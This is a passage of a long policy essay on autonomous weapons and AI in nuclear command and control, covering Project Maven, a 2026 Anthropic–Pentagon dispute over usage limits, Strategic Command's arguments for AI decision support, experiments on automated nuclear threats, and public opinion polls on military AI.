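Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it elsewhere. They could probably write a much stronger text there, but Russia, the United States and Israel, which are among the countries most likely to use the weapons, would be unlikely to sign it. Campaigners hope that a ban would stigmatise the weapons even for states outside it, as they believe the landmine treaty did. But that treaty has lately become a weaker precedent, because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty for fear of a Russian attack.

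### Google and Project Maven

Engineers can refuse to work on a weapon without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. The best-known refusal began in 2018, when Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology", and several resigned.

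Maven's software labelled vehicles and people in video so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. It was not an autonomous weapon, but the employees worried about where it would lead, since a program that can find a truck in a video can also help aim a weapon at it.

The Google employees who protested against Project Maven won most of what they asked for. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. But the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company willing to do military work, became the main contractor, and Maven grew from a video-labelling project into a system that commanders use to find and rank targets. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles.

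### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute was between the Pentagon and a willing supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already running on classified military networks. The company's terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early that year the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

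Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. His reasons differed from those of Stop Killer Robots. He wrote that today's AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous ones, such as those in use in Ukraine, and thought that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. His argument about reliability is the technical argument of the 1980s, and it would no longer apply once the company judged the models reliable enough.

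Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but they objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But a government gives up little by promising not to do something it has no plans to do, and companies often refuse to sell things. The government could have bought from someone else. Instead, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its software under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, and to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was dangerous.

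About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued, and in late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while that case continued.

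### Rivals, staff and customers

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work within hours of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published was looser. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not forbid autonomous weapons. Anthropic had wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not change by itself. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "lawful use" standard.

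Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic and warned that the Pentagon was trying to play the companies off against each other. Dozens later supported Anthropic in a court brief. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

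A campaign called QuitGPT also urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day. Altman soon conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it looked opportunistic. The company kept the contract but added firmer wording on the surveillance of Americans. The protest did much less to tighten the clause on weapons. Customers may have cared more about being spied on than about drones in other countries, or Altman may have found the surveillance wording easier to renegotiate.

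### The missile question

Nuclear weapons came up in the dispute only as a hypothetical case. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

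The two accounts can't both be right, and no public record shows which one is. Either way, the example was a poor test of Anthropic's limits. Interceptors already use specialised software to track and hit a warhead, and a language model would be an odd choice for the job. Interceptors also target machines, not people, and many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would allow systems that automatically destroy incoming missiles, subject to rules. But the example did suggest that a supplier's conditions might lead to the destruction of one of the country's cities.

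Neither of Anthropic's two limits mentioned nuclear command. There is no public sign that the company and the Pentagon argued about using Claude to assess a nuclear warning or draw up options for a president. Both uses would be decision support, which Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons did not cover. So the year's most public fight over military AI had little to do with the uses that worry Kimball and Shanahan most.

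### If another supplier steps in

The obvious objection to refusing is that someone else will do the work, perhaps with fewer qualms. Both cases support this objection, since Palantir took over Google's work and OpenAI stepped in within hours in the other case. A company that refuses also loses its influence over how the armed forces use the technology, and its most scrupulous engineers are no longer there to notice a problem.

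Some people who refuse to build autonomous weapons would say that an engineer who thinks the work is wrong is not obliged to do it just because a colleague is willing. That view is respectable, and it justifies an individual's refusal, but it gives little reason to expect fewer autonomous weapons.

A practical reply is also available: replacing a model takes time and effort. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, and news reports said that American forces were still using it in the first strikes on Iran, within a day of Trump's order. If Claude were easy to replace, the Pentagon would not have needed six months, and nobody would have threatened to use a mobilisation law to get it. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or force the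 companies to comply. The staff who wrote "We Will Not Be Divided" understood this, but each of their employers had an incentive to give in first and win the contract.

Refusal can also change the terms that others accept. OpenAI might not have published any wording on autonomous weapons if Anthropic had not made the subject a public issue. Google kept its pledge for more than six years and had to explain itself when it dropped it. These gains are modest, and a new executive or a larger contract can undo them. They suggest that a refusal achieves more when it is public and when staff at other companies join in.

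The Iran war also showed how narrow a refusal can be. Anthropic had refused to supply a weapon that acts alone, but the Washington Post reported that its model Claude was being used in Palantir's Maven system to help suggest and prioritise targets. Anthropic's limits permitted this because officers still approved the strikes. The Maven system is the successor to the project that Google's staff had refused to work on.

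Workers will find it harder to object as more of this work becomes secret. The Maven protest could start because Google employees found out about the contract and told one another. A company whose model runs on a classified network may not know how officers use it, and most of its engineers won't. Hundreds of Google employees raised this problem in April 2026, when they asked Pichai to turn down classified military work altogether. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

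## The case for using AI and against the campaigners' account

The heads of US Strategic Command agree with campaigners that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They think AI would help that person make a better decision, and that the present system, with its old computers and scattered data, has its own dangers.

### What Strategic Command wants

Cotton (2024) made this case in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* to military IT and intelligence staff in Omaha on 28 October. He said the United States faced two nuclear-armed near-peers for the first time, and that China was likely to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. But many of his complaints were about data. People still entered it by hand, the formats didn't match, and new systems waited a long time for permission to operate, so a leader could receive incomplete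 or contradictory reports. Cotton wanted machine learning to sort the data, and "human-led decision support tools" for emergencies. He added that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that the then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) thought AI could give leaders more "decision space". His successor, Richard Correll, has taken a similar view. The magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* quotes him on using "data advantage, for decision advantage", and by March 2026 he was telling Congress that AI was already integral to the command's mission.

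These statements are vague. In 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggested replacing "AI" in Cotton's sentences with "computer analysis", which makes them mundane. Nobody would be surprised to learn that an algorithm sifts satellite data for missile launches. Read this way, Cotton's plans are less alarming, but his case is also weaker, because he gave few reasons to think that the new software would do the job better than the old.

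The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* quotes another general, who was more specific about communications. The general expected signals to go "in 100 different directions", with an enemy controlling some of the links, and said a human operator could not work out the safest route for an order, so "AI has to be part of that". This is one of the better cases for AI, because a badly chosen route might delay an order but could not lead crews to accept a forged one as long as they still checked that orders were authentic.

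### Fewer false alarms

Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who has written about modernising nuclear command, argued that if the armed forces trust AI to help analyse satellite images and intercepted messages, they should also use it to aid nuclear decisions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The comparison works for some tasks. Missile tests and space launches give engineers many real examples of rocket launches, so they can measure how well a program recognises one. There are no real examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, so a program might be excellent at detecting launches but untested at judging whether a launch is part of an attack.

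An example with invented numbers shows what better detection could and couldn't do. Suppose warning systems pick up 2,500 events a year that need a closer look, about the rate of routine conferences that Senators Hart and Goldwater counted in 1979 and 1980. Software that mistakes one event in 10,000 for an attack would cause a false alarm about every four years. Software ten times better would cause one about every 40 years, a large gain. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one per cent a year and that neither version would miss one. About 96 per cent of the first version's attack warnings would be false, and the better version would reduce that to about 70 per cent. A president would be right to wait for other evidence in both cases.

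Both sides can also cite past errors. In 1967 a solar flare disrupted NORAD's radars, and analysts at first suspected Soviet jamming. A program that compared radar faults with observations of the sun might have suggested the real cause sooner, but only if someone had thought to give it those observations. Designers can overlook such things. The Greenland radar gave a false alarm because its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon.

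Wellerstein worries about what happens after a mistake. Cold War officers knew their machines were fallible. Engineers could usually trace an error to a specific cause, such as a broken chip, and officers took that into account when they read later warnings. People can describe the typical errors of a machine-learning program without knowing why it makes them. That may be enough if they test the program hard and train its operators well. Cotton told his Omaha audience that he could not match industry salaries for people who understand AI, so he may find it hardest to keep the staff who can best catch its mistakes.

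Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, sees benefits in AI, but he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a program integrating all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the false attack for a real one. A realistic exercise contains the same data as an attack, and only someone who could look beyond those data could tell them apart.

Whether a program would have been right depends on where it got its data. A program connected directly to the sensors, which had detected nothing, would have had no attack to report, but one that relied on NORAD's output would have been wrong.

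### More time for the president

The most appealing argument for AI is probably that it could save time. If software checked a warning in five minutes instead of ten, the president would have five more minutes to think.

But the president gets those minutes only if nobody else uses them. Cotton wanted "faster and better decisions", which is not the same as more time for each decision. If Strategic Command's planners came to expect an answer sooner because the analysis arrived sooner, the president would be as rushed as before. Kimball expects AI to shorten the time for judgment for much the same reason. His worry about options devised by an algorithm is weaker than it sounds, since presidents already choose from a list that planners wrote in advance. A planner can at least explain why an option is on the list, though.

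The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that giving up launch on warning would provide far more time. A president who waited would have hours rather than five extra minutes. Waiting would not make a real attack less terrible, but launching early would not save the cities under attack either.

Some critics object to a different proposal from the one Cotton made. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes how Cold War crises might have gone if leaders had trusted AI to decide on a launch or a pre-emptive strike. That is a good argument against automated launch, which Cotton had already ruled out.

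### Rivals who do not hold back

In August 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), Cotton told reporters that the United States forbids AI from authorising nuclear operations but that China and Russia might not. Two months later, he said that America's adversaries were advancing in AI, and that the United States was ahead and had to extend its lead.

The worry behind this is that a state's deterrent could fail even if its missiles were intact. If a rival's AI found mobile launchers quickly and planned attacks faster than the state could respond, the rival's leaders might come to believe that a first strike would work. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin take this worry furthest. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, which Air University also carried, they blamed hypersonic weapons for the shrinking time to respond. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they asked whether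 the present system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered, "We do not know."

If a rival's AI threatens a state's missiles and submarines, the state can hide them better or build sturdier communications instead of putting AI in its own nuclear command. Faster advice from AI helps mainly if the state plans to launch before an attack lands. The case for AI in nuclear command is therefore weak for the United States, which has submarines at sea. It is stronger for Pakistan, but a government with seconds to identify an incoming missile is also least able to check a program's output.

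Cotton's reasoning also applies to his rivals. A Chinese general who heard that the Americans were ahead and meant to extend their lead would have good reason to ask for more AI. Beijing's position was more settled than Cotton implied. Three months after his August remark, Xi joined Biden in supporting human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Lin accepts that a rival's AI can endanger a state, but he doubts that a treaty can help, because inspectors could not verify compliance. He concludes that governments should focus on the risks they can control, which come from their own use of AI.

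### Which uses are worth the risk

Lin's article appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2025. He thinks most writing on the subject is too negative because it treats AI as one thing. Giving ChatGPT the launch codes would be absurd, but an officer who lets a word processor finish a sentence is also using AI in nuclear command, and nobody minds. Most serious proposals are somewhere between. Lin considers a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

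- A mistake would do little harm.
- Businesses are working on something similar, so the armed forces can learn from them.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against a clear truth.
- The rest of the system can carry on without the AI.
- There is an independent way to prevent the worst results of a failure.

Predictive maintenance does well on almost all of these. Planning a cruise missile's flight path in peacetime does fairly well, since officers can spend weeks checking the result. Recommending a course of action in a crisis and judging an enemy's intentions both do badly, because no one can check the answer in time. Lin also sees a use for AI in security. The Pentagon continuously reviews people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of trouble such as debt or drug use, and AI could flag cases for a person to examine. It might also recognise authorised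 staff by the way they walk.

Early warning is the difficult case because it meets only some of Lin's conditions. Engineers can check whether a program recognises launches, and officers can carry on without it if they keep the raw sensor data on another screen. But they have almost no time to review its output, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Lin warns against reducing the conditions to a single score, but he also says a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. That could mislead a hurried official, since a use might meet five conditions and still be unacceptable for failing the sixth.

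Lin also argues that no one can judge the AI apart from the nuclear forces it supports. The United States could reduce the danger of a false warning by scrapping its silo-based missiles, which a president would feel pressed to launch early. Lin takes no position on whether it should, but his argument implies that the same software could be reasonable to use in one country and reckless in another.

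His more recent work is gloomier. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots and overwhelming leaders with a "firehose" of information. Cotton wants AI because leaders already have too much information. Both could be right, depending on whether the software removes more information than it adds and whether it removes the right information.

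### Are people worried about the wrong thing?

In the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2025) argues that people fear the wrong thing. He opens with a president who has perhaps two or three minutes to decide whether to launch hundreds of missiles, which Keating calls an absurd amount of time for any important decision. On this view, the main danger is an unprepared person, which long predates AI. AI Frontiers makes a similar point with the 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, whose fictional president complains that he and his staff spent more time on a Supreme Court nomination than on whether to launch a nuclear strike.

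Keating developed the argument in a July 2026 podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026). His reporting had made him less worried that AI would seize nuclear weapons and more worried that people would use them with AI "helping them along". He wanted to know whether AI had helped select the school in Minab, for example, but thought it mattered more that someone had apparently supplied outdated information marking it as a military target, and that the Pentagon's leaders had some contempt for rules of engagement.

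This is a fair correction to people whose idea of the danger comes from *The Terminator*, but less so to the campaigners. Parke and Kimball also worry mostly about people being misled or rushed by software, and Keating asks what a human in the loop is worth if all the human's information comes from AI. He concludes that people should worry more about the nuclear weapons than the AI, which is almost exactly what ICAN believes. A president who has never thought about nuclear war would also be more likely to rely on an AI's recommendations, which makes those recommendations more dangerous. Rehearsals would help with that and don't require new software.

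One advocate of an American dead hand told Keating that anyone who doesn't trust people to design a good enough AI shouldn't trust them with nuclear weapons either. Keating agreed, though he is more sceptical about the weapons. But trusting people with the weapons is different from trusting them to design the AI, because a person can show restraint in a crisis without being able to write down in advance what restraint would require in every possible crisis.

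### Is it inevitable?

At the Chicago assembly of Nobel laureates in July 2025, a reporter working on an article for Wired asked a dozen or so nuclear experts about AI. *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the reporter's separate essay for Angry Planet, recounts that they thought AI and nuclear weapons would inevitably be combined and that their answers were "not comforting". The experts gave this forecast as a warning, at a meeting on how to prevent nuclear war, but people now quote it as a reason to stop resisting.

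The forecast is probably right. Shanahan considers indirect use of AI all but certain, and Keating reported that Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had installed ChatGPT on Venado, a supercomputer that simulates nuclear tests. The laboratory has since moved Venado to its classified network.

Some use of AI in the nuclear system looks inevitable, but having AI advise the president during an attack does not. Governments can still choose among the uses on Lin's list. Even the Soviet engineers who built Perimeter, who had a strong motive to automate retaliation, seem to have left the last step to officers in a bunker.

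### Tying a leader's hands

Some deterrence specialists see a possible advantage in automation that makes them more worried about it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, start from the problem that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe. Strategists compare such a standoff to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve.

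Leaders can already do this in part by making a threat in public, so that backing down would be humiliating, or by letting junior officers launch nuclear weapons. In each case a person must still decide to start a nuclear war, and may refuse. A computer would carry out its instructions even if the result were suicidal, unless its programmers had designed it not to. Even then the leader would not be completely committed, since someone has to switch the system on and might be able to switch it off.

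Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments, all using their scenario in which Russia makes a nuclear threat to keep NATO out of Estonia. Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch in one version and left it to an AI system in the other. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

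| Respondents | Belief that Russia would launch if defied | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39 per cent either way | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

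In the first experiment, 20 per cent of the citizens who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But 42 to 47 per cent supported defying Russia whichever version they read, so automating the threat did not give Russia a clear win. The automated scenario in that experiment also stated bluntly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the second experiment to make the test harder, which may be why the effect on support became too uncertain to support a conclusion.

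Each citizen read only one version, whereas every member of parliament read both, in random order. Showing people both versions gets more information out of a small sample, but it also makes it easier for them to guess what the researchers are comparing. The most striking result is the nine-point effect among politicians, which oddly appeared without any change in how likely they thought a launch was. Besides uncertainty about the machine, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt it would be easier to justify to voters why they backed down if the threat was unprecedented.

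They had also expected automation to work against the threatening state by making the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation had neither effect, perhaps because a nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed those opinions close to their limits.

The experiments cover one country's reaction to one crisis, and survey respondents don't face a real risk of losing a city. A real government would also find it harder to convince others that it has an automated system because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their later article, if such a system brings leverage, a government has a reason to claim falsely that it has one.

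Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless call automating a nuclear threat "extremely dangerous" and say NATO countries should not do it. They want governments to threaten sanctions against any state that builds such a system, and NATO to rehearse its response in war games.

There is also some evidence that an automated threat could backfire. Keating asked a former head of Strategic Command what he would do if North Korea automated its launches. He doubted it would, but said that if it did, he would recommend a much more aggressive American posture, including in targeting North Korea. Keating had also played a Chinese general in a war game about Taiwan run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. His group switched on an AI targeting system but kept a person in charge of firing, as did essentially everyone who played, and he came away thinking people see giving up control as an escalation in itself. The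 British surveys asked whether respondents would defy Russia, but not whether they would want to destroy the launch system first or build one of their own.

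## What the public accepts and rejects

Surveys since 2018 suggest that people dislike weapons that kill without a human decision but accept most other military uses of AI, including some that campaigners consider dangerous. This is narrower support than campaigners against autonomous weapons claim. They say that most people agree with them, and cite a December 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The poll asked people in 26 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 61 per cent opposed using them in war. Pollsters have hardly asked about AI in nuclear command.

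### Six uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which Ipsos carried out from late January 2026. It covered 9,000 internet users, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Four of those countries have nuclear weapons. The survey did not include Russia, India or Israel.

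Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses had no direct part in killing and three did. Within each group of three, the AI took over more of the work from one question to the next. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| Use of AI | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
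|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
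| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

Fully autonomous lethal force received the lowest average rating in all nine countries. But the gap between it and the next-lowest use was modest, ranging from about a fifth of a point in Taiwan to two-thirds of a point in Germany. In every country, the average rating was well into the upper half of the scale for target identification, the kind of software that campaigners condemned in the Iran war.

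Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1 to 7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The error hardly matters for most of the results, since almost every average is above 4, but it changes how to interpret the British average of 3.89. With a midpoint of 3.5, the British would seem mildly in favour of fully autonomous lethal force, when in fact their average is very slightly on the opposing side. The margin of error on that average is about 0.14, so the safest reading is that British opinion was evenly divided, with many people far from the middle on either side.

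The even split among the British is surprising because, in the same survey, they averaged 6.13 out of 7 on the statement that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. Americans averaged 6.05 on that statement and still rated the autonomous weapon at 4.31. In Spain the two figures were 6.09 and 4.87.

Some of this gap probably comes from the wording. The survey described the weapon as an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which may have made people think of a machine shooting down missiles. Someone could also believe that an officer who switches on such a system has kept control of it. Stop Killer Robots would dispute that, but its treaty proposal would regulate some defensive systems rather than ban them. Jungherr and colleagues expect people's moral objections would have been more closely tied to their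 ratings if the question had described an offensive weapon.

Many people also gave no opinion. In France 28.5 per cent chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six questions unanswered, so the averages in the table may slightly overstate how permissive the public is.

### Why moral objections predict so little

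Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes go with support for military AI. They compared people's ratings of the six uses with their other views, including whether AI benefits society, whether military force is sometimes justified, and whether lethal autonomous weapons are morally wrong.

To compare attitudes that vary by different amounts, the researchers measured each one in standard deviations, a unit based on how far answers typically lie from the average. If two people were otherwise alike in the survey's measures, the one who was a standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society would rate the six military uses about 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale. In a similarly matched pair, a person one standard deviation more morally opposed to autonomous weapons would rate them only 0.02 points lower, a difference too small to tell from zero.

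A figure near zero is roughly what we would expect even if people mean their moral objections, because five of the six uses stop short of a machine killing on its own. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide who dies has no obvious reason to mind software that reads satellite photographs. When the researchers looked only at fully autonomous lethal force, the same difference in moral opposition lowered the rating by 0.17 points, though seeing AI as beneficial still raised it by 0.74.

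These figures also describe differences between people, so they can't show how much a belief matters when nearly everybody holds it. If everyone in a country objected equally to killer robots, the objection wouldn't help predict who supported them, but it might still be why politicians were afraid to buy them.

The result poses a different problem for arms control groups. Kimball and Shanahan worry most about software that shapes what leaders believe, but public unease about autonomous weapons does not seem to extend to such software. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that someone would have to explain the connection to the public. Humanitarian campaigns have so far concentrated on autonomous weapons, an issue on which most of the public already agrees with them.

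People who saw more danger in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military uses, by 0.13 points for each standard deviation. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people may think their country can't leave such a powerful and dangerous technology to its enemies, or that people who follow AI closely see both its risks and its uses. Another possible explanation is that some respondents tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise all these scores together. A single survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right. But groups that campaign on the dangers of AI in general should not assume that people who fear AI will oppose its military use.

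The pattern fits earlier research. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, 29 of them on security. They report that people are more willing to accept AI that helps a person do a job than AI that replaces human judgment. People may be comfortable with decision support because it looks like help, even though the person using it may end up relying on it completely.

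### What Americans said during the Anthropic dispute

On 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79 per cent thought a person "should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force". The share was 81 per cent among both Republicans and Democrats. In the same poll, 54 per cent said they were "very concerned" about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement".

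Twenty-one per cent of respondents wanted the United States to develop and deploy such weapons, and 49 per cent wanted it to research them without deploying them. About 70 per cent would therefore allow at least research, while 13 per cent opposed even that. Campaigners can fairly say that few Americans want these weapons in use, but most Americans would not go as far as banning their development.

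The poll also has some encouraging results for the engineers and companies who have refused military work. Asked by Morning Consult to choose, 53 per cent of respondents said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, and 29 per cent said they should have to give the military full access. These opinions may not have been very firm, because only 12 per cent had heard a lot about the Anthropic dispute, while 56 per cent had heard little or nothing. People who first meet a question in a survey are often influenced by its wording.

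In a second Morning Consult poll, of 2,200 adults in early March, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked whether the military should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight. Two-thirds said it definitely or probably should. Because the question combined the two uses, respondents who cared only about surveillance could not say so. The protests against OpenAI suggest that many people did care more about surveillance.

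### Objections that depend on something

In the February poll 75 per cent also said that AI was not *yet* reliable enough for life-or-death decisions in war unless people oversaw it. Since 79 per cent said that humans should always make the final decision, at least 54 per cent must have given both answers. The reasons behind them differ, because a rule that humans must always decide would apply however reliable AI became.

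According to Jungherr and colleagues' summary of *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026), some people oppose lethal autonomy because they think it wrong to take humans out of life-and-death decisions, and others because they doubt that the weapons will work well or lead to good results. The second group could change their minds if the weapons improved. The computer scientists who based their case on unreliable software in the 1980s faced the same problem, and so does Anthropic. Polls that measure only support for or opposition to autonomous weapons count both groups together, so they can't show how much opposition would remain if the weapons worked better.

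Public opposition to military AI also depends on what rival countries are doing. In a 2015 survey experiment on Americans, Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when people read that other countries were developing them. In an August 2018 Brookings survey of 2,000 American internet users, support for using AI in warfare rose when the question mentioned that adversaries were working on it. The pattern was similar in 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them.

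People who want a weapon only because an enemy might have it should welcome an agreement under which neither side has it. Their conditional support is often taken as proof that public opposition is shallow, and governments can exploit it, since there will always be a rival to point to. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, found that majorities of both parties favoured an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, 2025). Those respondents might have reconsidered if the pollsters had told them that Russia would probably stay outside the treaty, or that nobody knew how to check whether a drone's software complied.

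A differently worded question can draw much more support for AI control. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 35% of likely American voters under 40 supported giving an advanced AI control of all the world's largest militaries, with the stated purpose of reducing deaths in war. Those militaries include most of the ones with nuclear weapons, so taken literally, these voters also supported giving the AI control of nuclear arsenals. Probably few of them thought of it that way. The question's wording included the promise of fewer deaths but no explanation of how the AI would achieve this.

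### The missing nuclear question

Polls that ask the public directly about AI in nuclear warning or launch are very hard to find, and none of the large surveys above did so. AI Frontiers predicts a public outcry if a government let AI run its nuclear decisions. That is likely, but the prediction rests on general figures about trust in AI, such as a July 2026 YouGov poll in which 73 per cent of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11 per cent did. The closest figure on warning is from the Gallup poll that Axios covered, in which 41 per cent thought AI would help to detect military threats, but these could include hackers as well as missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments did describe an automated nuclear launch system, but it belonged to Russia, and the questions were about how Britain or NATO should respond to it.

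The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. Among respondents, 96 per cent agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. The sample was small (111 people, according to the same institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*), and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, supported the work. But with majorities this large, a different sponsor seems very unlikely to have got a different result.

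The 42 specialists in nuclear and related weapons who took an extra set of questions gave more useful answers. When asked for the three greatest risks that AI poses to nuclear weapon systems, 62 per cent included erroneous or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and the same share included automation bias when time is short. Both risks concern AI that advises people, which the public seems fairly relaxed about, judging by its ratings of conventional uses. Nobody has tested whether the specialists could persuade the public by explaining their concerns, or whether people would decide that a president with a computer's help is better than one without it.

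Polling people on whether AI should launch nuclear weapons would add little, since nearly everyone would say no and the American and Chinese governments already agree that it should not. A more informative poll would describe a president with ten minutes to decide, and ask whether a program should be allowed to recommend an option that the president's advisers could not check. Even then, survey answers may not predict what people do when a machine is advising them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, has this problem.

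Americans are evenly split on abolishing their nuclear arsenal. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans*, 49 per cent approved of reducing the arsenal, while 39 per cent supported dismantling all of it and 39 per cent opposed this. Support for dismantling it was 29 per cent in 2016. It is much higher among Democrats, at 58 per cent, than among Republicans, at 21 per cent.

### Whether people trust the human

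People support human control more easily in general than when they think about which human would have it. *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* (El Baz, 2023) reported that 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden was president at the time, and 73 per cent of Republicans were uncomfortable, compared with 48 per cent of Democrats.

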